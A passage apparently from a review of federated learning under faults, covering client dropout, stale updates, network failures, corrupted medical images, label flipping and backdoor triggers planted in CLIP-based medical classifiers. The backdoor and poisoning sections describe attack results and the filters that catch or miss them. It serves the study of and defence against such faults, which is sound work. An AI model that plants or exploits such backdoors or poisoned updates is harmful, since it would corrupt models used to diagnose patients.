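None of these experiments injects a sensor fault into a federation of robots, and apparently no published study does. Flipped bits and random actions are poor substitutes for sensor faults. A robot that acts at random earns low rewards, which both Wan and colleagues' alarm and FedDIA can detect. Neither method would catch the robot from the first section that has adapted to a drifting range sensor, because its reward doesn't drop and its test results keep improving. If the reward depends on measured distance, as it does for the simulated drones, a sensor fault can even make a bad policy look good.

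Researchers don't appear to have injected faults into a federation of physical robots either. The closest work is *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which used healthy physical robots at different sites to train a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. With two sites, the federated model scored 55.0%, compared with 70.8% for a model trained on pooled data. With three sites, the scores were 43.3% and 67.8%. The two approaches had performed equally well in simulation. The gap probably arose because real sites differ in camera position, lighting and background as well as in their tasks. A fault filter that works on identical simulated robots may therefore fail on real ones, because healthy real robots will differ much more from one another.

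The best record of faults in physical robots comes from a fleet that isn't federated. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 two-armed robots practised packing phones for a day and sent their recordings to shared servers. Nobody injected faults, but 30 incidents affected 22 robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, nine with faulty joints, batteries, sensors or other hardware, and two with a robot that wasn't ready. Some incidents shared a cause, as when a computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped within two minutes of each other.

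The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults, because the system restarted each failed robot's software separately while the others kept working. Checkpoints protected the training servers, whose state would have taken hours to rebuild. The researchers also replayed the day's records with a full restart after every fault. In the replay, the fleet collected 92% as many episodes as it actually had if each restart took two minutes, and 74% as many if each took ten.

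Restarting a robot creates a risk that bit-flip experiments leave out. The servers may still be calculating an action for the old program when the new one starts. If the new program carries out that action, the robot moves according to an outdated camera image. If it records the action, the model trains on a mismatched image and action, and no error message appears. To prevent this, the system labels every message with the identity of the program that sent it and discards replies meant for a program that has ended.

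## Experiments with participants that crash, drop out or arrive late

When a client crashes or loses its connection, FedAvg averages the remaining updates, so training doesn't necessarily slow down as it did in the ten-client example, where one client sent zeros. The harm depends on what information only the missing client's data contained and on how long the client is missing.

### One participant absent for most of the training

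Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026), in *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, tested such failures in the small federations that companies and hospitals form. Four participants, or six or eight in some runs, trained a model together for 30 rounds. One participant joined only two rounds, at the start, in the middle or at the end. In other runs, it joined the first two rounds and the last two, to imitate a crash with a late recovery.

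The experiments used two collections of photographs (with 10 and 100 classes), census records with two classes, forest records with seven, and measurements from two groups of solar power stations. They also varied how unevenly the data was split among the participants. In the most extreme split, each participant had classes that no other participant had.

On the photographs, the model's score jumped while the participant was present and fell back over the next few rounds after it left. Taking part for two rounds in the middle of training therefore had little effect on the final score. When the participant returned for the last two rounds, the model regained part of the lost score, and it regained more if the participant had also been there at the start. Even then, the model scored lower than one trained without the failure.

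The softmax gradient from the section on poisoned data helps explain the forgetting. When no remaining participant has records of class $k$, the gradient for that class is always the predicted probability $p_k$ times the record's features, so every training step makes the model less likely to predict $k$. The last layer of a neural network classifier behaves the same way. The gradient fades only as $p_k$ approaches zero, and by then the model hardly ever predicts the class.

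A late return did not always help. When the missing participant was the only one with certain classes, the timing of its two rounds hardly mattered. On heavily skewed census records, the missing participant's return lowered the score. That participant had the most records, mainly of one class, while the other three together had more of the other class. Stricker and colleagues think the sudden change disrupted the model.

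For the solar power forecasts, the researchers compared a convolutional network with an LSTM, a type of network that carries information along a sequence of measurements. The LSTM's score fluctuated less after the failure. They attribute this to its memory, but an LSTM's memory works only within an input sequence, not between training rounds, so the reason is unclear.

The failed participant will still need the finished model, but the model did noticeably worse on that participant's records than one trained without the failure. Adding participants with similar data narrowed this gap, but adding participants with new classes of their own could widen it.

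Operators would like to know in advance whose absence would do the most harm. Stricker and colleagues tried to predict this with the Shapley value, which measures how much a participant adds, on average, to every possible group of the others. In one test it identified a participant with very unusual data, and the model performed best when that participant was missing. But it did not rank the other participants reliably, and the server needs its own test data to calculate Shapley values.

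### A higher score after a crash

In many federations, each participant tests the shared model on records it has kept out of training, and the server combines the results. A participant that has crashed cannot run its test. Stricker and colleagues therefore calculated each score twice, with and without the missing participant's test records. Without those records, the model looked better than it was on all three kinds of data. Differences in the classes participants had mattered more than differences in their number of records. For one group of solar stations, the gap between the two scores seemed to widen as training went on.

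The gap was small when the remaining participants still had examples of every class. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025), an earlier study that used only photographs, reports one such case. The failure cut the combined test set from 4,311 images to 1,850, but each of the 100 classes still had at least three images, and the score barely changed. When the researchers made the classes more uneven, the score again became too optimistic.

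A hypothetical example shows how this can affect a decision. Two general hospitals and a specialist clinic use federated learning to train a model that sorts chest scans into healthy, pneumonia and a rare lung disease. Each site has 1,000 test scans. At the general hospitals, half are healthy and half show pneumonia. The clinic has 400 healthy scans, 400 with pneumonia and 200 with the rare disease, which neither general hospital treats.

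Before the clinic's server crashes, the model classifies 90% of each group correctly. After the crash, training continues at the general hospitals, and the model improves to 92% on healthy and pneumonia scans but eventually labels every case of the rare disease as pneumonia.

| Measure | Before the crash, all three sites | After the crash, two general hospitals | After the crash, all three sites |
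|---|---|---|---|
| Scans classified correctly | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Macro F1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Rare cases recognised | 90% | No cases to test | 0% |

Stricker and colleagues used macro F1 as their main score for classification. For each class, F1 combines the share of cases the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores, giving every class equal weight. It is therefore more sensitive than plain accuracy to a model forgetting a rare disease, but only if the test set contains that disease.

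The server receives only the results in the middle column, so the crash appears to have improved the model. Suppose the clinic returns and, after several more rounds, the model recognises half of the rare cases and 91% of the other scans. Over all three sites, it has improved from 86% to 88%. The server's results, however, fall from 92% to 88%, because they include the clinic's test scans again.

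Many training programs use early stopping, which ends training when the score stops improving and keeps the best-scoring model. Here, that rule would keep the model that misses every rare case. A rule that approves models scoring above 90% would approve that same model and reject the better one. To avoid this, the server can limit score comparisons to rounds in which the same hospitals ran the test, and wait for the clinic's results before approving a model.

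### Why an earlier study found little damage

Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) reached a much more reassuring conclusion about FedAvg in *Keep It Simple*. They simulated a federation of three pasture sites, using real images from a camera system designed to guide a weed-spraying robot. The model had to distinguish three weeds from grass. Accuracy hardly changed when the largest site joined a random 75% of the rounds, and fell by less than 15% when it joined only 25%. For either of the smaller sites, the drop was under 5%.

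The two largest sites both had all three weeds and grass, and the smallest had grass and one weed, so losing any one site could not remove a weed from the training data. In Stricker and colleagues' most skewed test, the failure removed whole classes. The pasture sites also kept returning throughout training, while Stricker and colleagues' participant missed 26 or 28 of the 30 rounds.

In *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning*, Stępka, Gisolfi and colleagues (2025) kept the length of the absence the same and varied only the skew. Three clients learned to sort wines into three classes by exchanging models directly, without a server. One client dropped out for good after the fifth round. The table gives the average accuracy (%).

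| Division of the wine records | All clients stay | One client drops out | A stand-in replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| Into clusters of similar wines | 99 | 62 | 86 |
| By class | 97 | 55 | 82 |

The same permanent loss lowered accuracy by one percentage point when the clients had similar records and by 42 when each had its own class. For the last column, the remaining clients generated artificial records that fitted the lost client's final model, and trained on these in its place. The technique comes from attacks that reconstruct private training data. Hospitals may not want to use it, since the better it works, the more the artificial records may reveal about real patients.

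Losing a hospital that holds much of the training data can greatly reduce accuracy. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* used heart disease records from four hospitals, the largest of which had 41% of the training data. Without that hospital, accuracy was 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points lower under robust rules that depend on the number of faulty hospitals and not on their size. On skin images from six centres, the loss from removing the largest was 7.5 to 10.4 points under such rules. When these hospitals stayed in the federation and sent hostile updates instead, the results differed by less than four points from those without them, so a perfect filter would have prevented only a small part of the damage. Rules that depend on each centre's share of the data, such as a weighted median, did much worse on the skin images, where the largest centre held 53% of the training data. Under those rules,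 the loss from its attack was 16.1 to 25.1 points greater than the loss from its absence.

Huang and colleagues also found that a failed download did more harm than a failed upload. A site that misses a download continues training from its old model, so the server averages models with different starting points, which FedAvg is not designed to do. A site that cannot upload is just left out of the average.

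### When half the clients fail

Larger federations can lose many clients with little effect on accuracy if the failures are random. *AuditFL* tested 50 clients over 12 rounds at failure rates from 0% to 50%. Some clients sent nothing, some sent updates that failed the validity checks, and others announced updates that the server could not retrieve. In each case the server continued without them. At the highest rate, about 25 updates still arrived per round, and accuracy on handwritten digits stayed within a few tenths of a percentage point of the result without failures.

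The clients held uneven shares of the ten digits, but random failures seldom keep a client out for long. If each client has a 50% chance of failing in every round, only about one in 4,096 will miss all twelve rounds. The result is therefore weak evidence about a hospital whose server is down throughout training.

Real devices also differ in how often they fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Federated Learning Framework for Undependable Devices at Scale*, gave 250 simulated devices photographs from two of ten classes each and made some devices much less reliable than others. At an average failure rate of 30%, accuracy was about 8.5 percentage points lower than with reliable devices. At 40%, the model recognised only 26.5–30.5% of the images in the three classes that contributed least to training, compared with about 93% in the two that contributed most. (Some of this gap may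 arise because some classes are harder to recognise.)

In preliminary simulations for *FLOSS* (2025), clients dropped out in a pattern related to their data, and adding more clients did not raise accuracy unless the server corrected for the pattern. For example, if the cars that drive on mountain roads have the poorest connections, doubling the fleet does not increase the share of mountain data that reaches the server.

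### Waiting for late updates

If a server waits for stragglers, training may take a long time. *FTTE* (2025) tested FedAvg with half of the clients as stragglers. As their delay increased from 5 to 120 seconds, training time rose to as much as 275 minutes.

Garg, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn*, emulated 300 clients that joined and left during training. Methods that didn't track availability reached their target accuracy in 8 hours when all clients were available, but took more than 24 hours when only half were. A method given advance knowledge of which clients would be available still took about 8 hours, so the delay came mainly from selecting unavailable clients. In one test, immediately replacing unreachable clients cut the median round time from 259 seconds to 5, but a group of ten hospitals has no spare clients to use as replacements.

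If the server moves on, it has to decide what to do with an update that arrives later. Google's system for phones rejects nearly 22% of updates as too late, according to Garg and colleagues. The alternative is to accept a late update at a lower weight, for example by multiplying its weight by

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\tau} ,$$

where $\tau$ measures how late it is in rounds and $\beta$ sets the strength of the discount. An update two rounds late counts for half as much as a fresh one if $\beta=0.5$, and for a fifth if $\beta=2$. *FedQueue* (2026), a system for training across several supercomputing centres, tested this rule on unevenly divided handwritten digits. The best accuracy was 96.3% with $\beta=0.25$ but only 92.5% with $\beta=2$, probably because a heavy discount suppresses data that only the late clients have. Training reached 90% accuracy fastest with $\beta=0.5$.

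Using very old updates can be worse than using none. In an experiment in *FedSteer* (2026), half of the clients with rare labels had only a 4% chance of joining a round. SCAFFOLD and FedProx, two standard methods for limiting drift between clients, ended at about 5% accuracy. FedSteer trained stably because it adjusts old updates to follow the recent direction of the more active clients.

Garg and colleagues propose weighting a late update by its age and by the client's loss. A high loss suggests the model still has something to learn from that client's data. This weighting would help a specialist clinic that is often offline. But mislabelled records also produce a high loss, so the rule could give extra weight to a hospital with swapped diagnosis codes.

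Clients can also save their progress and resume after an interruption. The system built by Wang and colleagues allows this, but starts a client afresh if its saved model is too old. Garg and colleagues object that saving only defers the problem, because the shared model keeps changing while the client is away. Both positions are reasonable, because they concern interruptions of different lengths. A phone that loses its connection for ten minutes can avoid repeating work, while a hospital that returns after a week will probably have to start again.

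### Network faults and server crashes

A client can also be working but unreachable. In *Surviving the Edge*, Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which connection problems halt training in Flower, a widely used federated learning framework. Their clients ran in software containers with about the computing power of an early Raspberry Pi, while other software delayed messages, discarded data packets or shut clients down.

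| Fault | Tolerated | Training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in one direction | Up to 5 seconds, with slower training | Above 5 seconds |
| Lost packets | No effect below 30%; at 30–50%, training takes up to 220% longer | Above 50% |
| Failed clients | Up to 90%, with 23% more training time | Above 90% |

The limits on delay and packet loss come from TCP, the protocol that sets up connections and resends lost packets. If the delay exceeds five seconds, TCP gives up before making a connection. If more than half of the packets are lost, the memory that holds data for resending fills up. Mwanje and colleagues recommend more memory, although changing the memory settings made almost no difference in their tests.

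Three other TCP settings did help with long delays. They control how often a computer retries a connection, how long a connection may stay idle before the computer checks it, and how often it repeats the check. The default values suit federated learning poorly because clients send short bursts of data and then send nothing while they train. The researchers chose the test conditions with rural Africa in mind, where they say delays are typically 0.5 to 3 seconds and packet loss is 10–30%. Flower should therefore work there, though slowly.

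The figure for failed clients depends on changing Flower's settings so that a round can go ahead with only 10% of the clients. That is safe only if the remaining clients' data resemble everyone else's. With ten hospitals, the same setting would allow a round with only one, and that hospital's model would become the shared model.

The server can also crash, and an ordinary federation has only one. *DIST-FL* (2026) spreads the work over several servers, which agree on each step under a leader. In a test with nine servers, training continued when four servers other than the leader crashed, and paused briefly when the leader crashed. When eight crashed at once, training stopped because too few remained to reach agreement.

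## Experiments with corrupted medical images and records

Unlike a crashed client, a hospital with damaged images or wrong records keeps sending updates, often of ordinary size, and the server averages them with the rest. Researchers have simulated this with stained tissue slides, noisy brain scans, hidden triggers and falsified diagnoses. They usually chose the fault themselves, often so that it would do visible harm. Their results are therefore better evidence of which defences react to a given fault than of how often such faults would harm patients.

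### Blood and grease on tissue slides

Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, compared accidental damage with deliberate attacks. Ten clients trained a neural network to sort images of colorectal tissue into nine classes, such as muscle, mucus and tumour. The researchers divided 100,000 images from 86 slides at random, so all clients had nearly the same mix of data. In each of the twelve rounds, three clients malfunctioned in one of these ways:

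- They trained on images with added artefacts, such as blood cells covering the tissue or spots of grease.
- They added random noise to what they sent.
- They reversed what they sent by multiplying it by a negative number.

Without a defence, the artefacts lowered the shared model's accuracy by 50–60%, the noise lowered it by 20–30%, and the reversed updates reduced it to chance. Konstantin and colleagues chose the artefacts and the noise to do about that much damage, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a laboratory would lose from a few grease spots.

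Their defence, ASMR, looks for clients whose models point in an unusual direction. The server works in four steps:

1. It divides each client's list of parameters by the length of that list as a vector, so that only the direction remains.
2. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients. This is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. Let $\bar d_p$ be client $p$'s mean distance from the other $n-1$ clients.
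3. It gives each client an outlier factor, which compares that client's mean distance with everyone else's:

$$\mathrm{OF}(p)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{o\neq p}\frac{\bar d_p}{\bar d_o}$$

4. It sorts the clients by this factor, finds the largest gap between two neighbours in the list, and excludes everyone above the gap. FedAvg then combines the rest.

Suppose seven healthy clients are 0.1 apart from one another, and three faulty clients are 0.5 from every other client. The mean distance to the other clients is 0.23 for a healthy client and 0.5 for a faulty one, which gives outlier factors of 0.82 and 1.89. The largest gap in outlier factors is between the two groups, so the server excludes the three faulty clients without needing their number in advance.

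The server could sort the clients' mean distances without computing the outlier factor. If $H$ is the sum of $1/\bar d_o$ over all clients, the formula for the factor simplifies to $(H\bar d_p-1)/(n-1)$, which increases linearly with $\bar d_p$, so the largest gap falls in the same place either way.

Konstantin and colleagues compared ASMR with three other filters: Multi-Krum, DnC and CFL. DnC drops the updates that stand out most along their main direction of variation. Multi-Krum and DnC both require the number of clients to exclude as an input, which the researchers set to three. CFL sorts clients into clusters and doesn't require this number. In a second test, four clients were unreliable and each malfunctioned with a probability of 75% per round, so the number of malfunctioning clients still averaged three but varied between rounds. The table gives the final accuracy (%).

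| Fault | Faulty clients per round | Multi-Krum | DnC | CFL | ASMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Three | 93.1 | 80.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Artefacts | Varies | 62.1 | 77.2 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Noise | Three | 92.6 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 92.4 |
| Noise | Varies | 90.2 | 86.8 | 85.2 | 92.5 |
| Reversed updates | Three | 93.3 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Reversed updates | Varies | 13.8 | 18.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
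| Mixture of all three | Three | 92.8 | 32.1 | 67.4 | 90.0 |
| Mixture of all three | Varies | 79.8 | 29.6 | 46.0 | 90.1 |

When set to exclude the correct number of faulty clients, Multi-Krum matched ASMR on each single fault and did 2.8 points better on the mixture. It failed when the number of faulty clients varied, because all four unreliable clients malfunctioned together in 32% of rounds, and Multi-Krum then excluded three of them and averaged in the fourth. Excluding three updates per round would catch only about 89% of the faulty updates even with a perfect ranking, and Multi-Krum caught 83–88%. Missed noisy updates lowered performance by about two points, while missed reversed updates ruined the model.

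An engineer who knew that four clients were unreliable could have set Multi-Krum to exclude four. This would have made the comparison fairer, although Krum's guarantee covers at most three faulty clients in ten.

ASMR caught every faulty update when all the faults were of one kind, and 95.6–98.0% of them when the kinds were mixed. The misses probably come from the largest-gap rule. A reversed model can lie so far from all the others that the largest gap is the one just below it, which leaves a moderately noisy client on the healthy side.

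The drop in accuracy from 93% to 62% with artefacts means that the model misclassified more than a third of the image patches instead of one in fourteen. The experiment can't show how many diagnoses would change, since a diagnosis is based on a whole slide. The test was also easy because the patches were divided at random. Patches from the same slide almost certainly ended up at several clients and in the test set, so the model was never tested on a new patient.

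### A filter that always excludes someone

ASMR sets no minimum size for the gap it uses to exclude clients. Any ten different scores have a largest gap, so the server excludes at least one client in every round, even when all ten are healthy. If the scores of ten healthy clients were drawn uniformly at random from some range, each of the nine gaps would be equally likely to be the largest, and the server would exclude five clients on average.

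The published tests reveal little about how ASMR behaves when no client is faulty. In the first test, three clients were always faulty. In the second, all four unreliable clients work properly in only one round out of 256 on average, and the four experiments with a varying number of faulty clients had 240 rounds in total. ASMR wrongly excluded at most 4% of healthy updates, but almost all the rounds behind that figure included at least one faulty client.

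Unnecessarily excluding a client does little harm when all clients have the same mix of images, but it could do a great deal of harm among nine general hospitals and a cancer centre. Suppose the general hospitals' models are 0.1 apart and the cancer centre's is 0.2 from each of them. The mean distances are then 0.11 for each general hospital and 0.2 for the cancer centre, so the server excludes the cancer centre in every round. The model trains without most of the tumours, and the server logs the centre as malfunctioning. Requiring a minimum gap between mean distances before excluding a client would help, but the right size depends on how much healthy hospitals differ, and ASMR's main attraction is that it needs no such setting.

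Konstantin and colleagues also assume that faults are independent, so faulty clients don't resemble one another. If six of ten laboratories used slide scanners with the same defect, their models might lie 0.1 apart and 0.5 from the healthy laboratories' models, which might also lie 0.1 apart. A faulty model's mean distance to the other nine would then be 0.28, compared with 0.37 for a healthy model, and the server would exclude the healthy laboratories.

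*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* measured how much influence each hospital had under the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping. These robust aggregation rules consistently discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease data, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 6% of the training records. In the breast cancer and skin data, larger institutions tended to lose influence. A hospital therefore can't tell from its size whether these rules will put its own patients at a disadvantage.

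Weighting the median by the number of records creates the opposite problem. A weighted median sorts the centres' values and returns the one at which the cumulative weight reaches half the total. In the skin data, the largest centre holds more than half of the training images, so the weighted median is always that centre's value. The other five centres contribute nothing, even when no centre is faulty.

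### Noise in brain scans

Blood on a slide can hide the tissue that a model needs to classify the image. Other medical models produce images, and a fault can shift the values in those images without making them look wrong. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns an MRI scan of the head into a synthetic CT scan. Radiotherapy planners need CT values to calculate how much radiation reaches each part of the body, and a synthetic scan spares the patient a real CT scan. Four centres trained the model for 20 rounds, and a fifth used data from its 23 patients only for testing.

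One centre at a time trained on corrupted images. The researchers blended each scan $x$ with random noise $n$ that had the same mean and standard deviation:

$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\, n$$

At $\gamma=0.1$ the anatomy is nine times as strong as the noise. At 0.5 they are equally strong, and at 1 only noise is left.

The study measured errors in Hounsfield units, the scale used for CT scans, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. A difference of 10 units equals 1% of water's capacity to weaken X-rays. Without added noise, the average error at the fifth centre was 107.1 units with FedAvg and 108.6 with the coordinate-wise median. The table shows that centre's error when one training centre was corrupted.

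| Corrupted centre | FedAvg, 10% noise | FedAvg, 50% | FedAvg, 100% | Median, 10% noise | Median, 50% | Median, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (15 patients) | 110.9 | 121.6 | 192.3 | 110.6 | 115.5 | 115.2 |
| B (14 patients) | 103.5 | 117.3 | 222.8 | 108.2 | 114.7 | 111.4 |
| C (21 patients) | 119.0 | 180.4 | 623.7 | 108.9 | 119.3 | 124.3 |
| D (29 patients) | 120.5 | 207.0 | 787.0 | 108.5 | 113.6 | 130.6 |

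Under FedAvg, pure noise at one of the two larger centres raised the model's error to 787 units, most of the difference between air and water, and the synthetic scans no longer showed any anatomy. This dramatic failure, the most extreme in the study, is probably not the most dangerous, since nobody would plan a treatment using such scans.

The lower noise levels matter more for patients. Raggio and colleagues argue that a server may be unable to distinguish 10% noise from ordinary differences between centres, and that the median's advantage is then less consistent. Their results support this for the two small centres, where 10% noise had little effect. But when centre C or D had 10% noise, the median gave a smaller error than FedAvg at every centre that tested the model. These differences are about as large as the variation between patients, so some caution is warranted.

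The median didn't remove all the damage. With the median, the error at centre C was 127 units when centre D trained on pure noise, compared with 98 without noise. Whether the extra 30 or so units would harm anyone depends on their direction. Random errors largely cancel along the path of a beam, but errors that consistently make the skull look too dense would change the calculated dose. The study reports image errors but not doses, so it doesn't show whether the dose would change. Raggio and colleagues warn that routine checks mostly test whether the anatomy is plausible and could miss such a shift.

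The experiment is a poor model of a broken scanner. The noise affected both the MRI and the CT images of a centre, which would require faults in two separate machines. It also differed at every point of every image, so some of its effect averaged out during training. A miscalibrated scanner that reads 3% too high repeats the same error in every image, so a test with 10% noise may understate the harm this smaller error would cause.

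Raggio and colleagues also found that a server that sees individual updates could usually tell whether a particular scan had been part of a centre's training data. With secure aggregation, the server did about as well as guessing, and image quality hardly changed. They recommend secure aggregation and the median as complementary protections, but tested them separately. A server can't compute a median from the sum that ordinary secure aggregation gives it, so with standard tools, hospitals would have to choose between hiding individual updates and filtering out a bad scanner.

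### A hidden trigger in medical images

Unlike noise, which can affect every scan, a backdoor affects only scans that contain its trigger. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in medical models built on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with words. Five clients trained only the final classification layer, using images of colorectal tissue, organs in CT scans or kidney cells. Each client's data had one dominant class.

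The researchers reported the attack's success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class. Under FedAvg, this rate reached 99.93% for colorectal tissue and 100% for kidney cells. The table also includes FedProx, which penalises large changes to the shared parameters, and FedPer, in which each client keeps its own final layer. All figures are percentages, and the ranges cover three strengths of attack.

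| Images | Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after poisoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | FedAvg | 84.7 | 18.7 | 99.9 |
| Colorectal tissue | FedProx | 75.5 | 76.0–76.3 | 51–56 |
| Colorectal tissue | FedPer | 75.8 | 82.2–83.0 | 9–11 |
| Organs | FedAvg | 90.1 | 33.2 | 70.8 |
| Organs | FedProx | 76.1 | 60.7–65.3 | 41–50 |
| Kidney cells | FedAvg | 59.0 | 32.1 | 100 |
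| Kidney cells | FedProx | 46.0 | 43.5–45.0 | 99.8–100 |

A backdoor is meant to leave ordinary accuracy intact, but in the two cases with the highest attack success rates under FedAvg, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 18.7% and from 59.0% to 32.1%. A hospital would notice the problem the first time it tested such a model's accuracy.

These may not be backdoors. Under FedAvg, all three attack strengths gave identical results, and on kidney cells FedPer also ended at exactly 32.07% accuracy and 100% attack success. A model that gave every image the attacker's label would produce this pattern, because its accuracy would equal that class's share of the test set and every image with a trigger would count as a successful attack. Telling a backdoor from a broken model requires counting how often images without the trigger also receive the attacker's label.

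FedProx on colorectal tissue is the more worrying case for patients. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 76%, the same as before the attack, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Yet the model assigned slightly more than half of the images with the trigger to the attacker's class. On kidney cells, FedProx also kept nearly all of its accuracy and the attack almost always succeeded, but that model misclassified more than half of all ordinary cells, so it is unlikely to be used clinically.

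FedPer's low success rate on colorectal tissue is about what chance would give with nine classes. The reason may be that the clients shared almost nothing. CLIP's image encoder was frozen and each client kept its own final layer, so a poisoner had little to pass on. (That makes the 100% on kidney cells hard to explain, unless that model too gave one answer to everything.)

To harm a patient with a backdoor, an attacker has to corrupt the training data and later get the trigger into that patient's image, for example by tampering with the imaging software. A scanner fault can do both without an attacker, because a badly calibrated scanner that leaves faint rings on the training images also leaves them on later patients' scans. An experiment with an artificial trigger can't show how often a model learns to rely on such accidental marks.

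### Wrong diagnoses in patient records

Falsified diagnoses are easy to simulate in tables of patient records, but good evidence about them is scarce. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) used 569 records of breast tumours, each with 30 measurements and a label of benign or malignant. Ten clients shared 397 of these records for training. Two clients relabelled benign tumours as malignant, at a flip rate of 30%. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 82%, and a filter combined with the Krum aggregation rule raised it to 92.8%.

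That would be a large effect from very few records. A flip rate of 30% at a fifth of the clients affects at most about 24 of the 397 training records, or 6%. The loss amounts to ten or eleven more errors among the 86 test patients. Most would presumably be false alarms, which lead to needless biopsies, whereas flipping labels in the other direction would cause the model to miss cancers.

The paper's numbers aren't reliable evidence, though. It says that its attack success rates were "adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and that its detection scores are expected values, so readers can't tell which results the researchers measured and which they assumed.

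Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, tested how falsified labels affect a model that sorts heartbeats from electrocardiograms by type of arrhythmia. They varied the share of malicious clients and compared three ways of changing labels. Targeted flips replaced one chosen type with another, untargeted flips replaced labels at random, and distance-based flips replaced a label with one as different from it as possible. Targeted flips affected the model's results less than the other two did.

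For a patient, a targeted flip may still be the worst of the three. If a dangerous arrhythmia makes up 2% of the heartbeats and the model misses every one of them, accuracy falls by only two points. Studies that report only accuracy will make such an attack look mild. Counting the missed cases for each type of heartbeat would show the harm.

The results also may not carry over to ordinary federated learning. In the split version, each client computes only the first layers of the model and sends the intermediate results to a server, which computes the rest. The client also sends the labels, which never leave the hospital in ordinary federated learning. The server could therefore count the labels and notice if a hospital suddenly reported twice as many cases of one arrhythmia.

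*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* reversed diagnoses in one of its attacks on the heart disease data, with each of the four hospitals acting as the attacker in turn. The main results average this attack with several others, so they don't isolate the effect of wrong diagnoses.

The study is clearer about which defences a group of four hospitals can use. Krum needs at least five hospitals to tolerate one faulty member, and Bulyan needs seven. With four, the trimmed mean averages the middle two values, exactly as the median does. If two of the four are faulty, none of the robust rules in the study has a valid guarantee. This would happen if two hospitals used the same record software and received the same faulty update.

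Small test sets make the harm to individual hospitals hard to measure. The Swiss hospital had 30 patients for training and 16 for testing, so one more misdiagnosis lowers its accuracy by about six percentage points. The study repeated the training 20 times, which reduces the influence of chance in training but not the uncertainty from having so few patients.

### Large losses without any fault

Hospitals differ so much that a federation can perform as badly with genuine data as it would under attack. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained a model on uncorrupted data to recognise abnormal activity in connected devices. Two of the ten clients had data from medical devices and patient monitors, and the other eight had data from industrial devices, networks and computers. The model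 estimated the probability that each record of activity was abnormal and raised an alarm when that probability exceeded 0.5.

With pooled data, the model's recall, the share of abnormal records it found, was 99.3%. With FedAvg, recall fell to 53.0%, and the number of missed abnormal records rose from 101 to 7,246. For the medical devices alone, recall fell from 99.5% to 29.0%.

Recall for the medical devices also swung from round to round. It was 100% in round 4, 64.5% in round 6, 99.9% in round 12, 0.3% in round 19 and 29.0% in round 20, the last round. An operator who saw this would probably suspect a failing monitor or an intruder. How good the method looks also depends on when training stops, since stopping eight rounds earlier would have given almost perfect recall.

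The model could still tell normal records from abnormal ones. Overall, it ranked the records by suspicion as well as the pooled model did, but it gave many abnormal ones a probability below 0.5. This is likely because abnormal records made up 95% of the medical test data and 47% of the rest, so the clients pulled the model's probabilities in different directions.

Robalino-Díaz and colleagues could therefore repair much of the damage without retraining the model. They used a fitted curve to adjust its output probabilities to match the observed frequencies. Recall for the medical devices rose to 99.0%. However, balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of abnormal and normal records classified correctly, was only 60.7%, so the model must have raised false alarms for 78% of the normal medical records.

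The pooled model was no better in this respect. Its published scores imply false alarms for nearly nine in ten normal medical records. A model that flagged every record would have a recall of 100%, and 95% of its alarms would be correct, because 95% of the records are abnormal. On the medical devices, the pooled model raised the alarm almost all the time, so nurses would learn to ignore it. The federated model raised practically no false alarms but missed 71% of the abnormal records.

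The design is too artificial to predict how many alarms a real ward would miss. A ward where 95% of records are abnormal would be unusual, and the model's inputs include the proportion of abnormal events in each record, which nearly gives it the answer. The paper also describes a test share of 20%, but its 22,698 test records are 32% of the stated total. The experiment is more useful as a control. A study that compares a poisoned federation with a pooled model could attribute a loss of this size to the poison, even though the same federation might have lost as much without it.

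A poorly chosen learning rate can have a similar effect. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* first trained its breast cancer model with the learning rate published by the benchmark's designers. The model collapsed in 10 of 20 runs, although all six regions were sending honest updates. The study then used a rate about a thirtieth as large.

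## Simulations of compromised vehicles

An intruder can mislead a fleet of cars by pairing a correct image with a wrong label, much as someone might falsify a diagnosis. Researchers have simulated this with photographs of roads, and have also simulated cars that send corrupted updates, lose their radio links or pass a corrupted model to their neighbours. All the vehicles existed only in software. The researchers chose how many were compromised, usually 10–40%, which may be far more than an attacker could compromise in practice.

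### A flooded road labelled as dry

A car that recognises standing water ahead can slow down before reaching it. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) simulated 100 cars that trained a shared model to recognise such road conditions. The images came from a collection of a million photographs taken from real vehicles, and each simulated car had its own mix of road conditions. Training lasted 60 rounds, each with 20 randomly selected cars.

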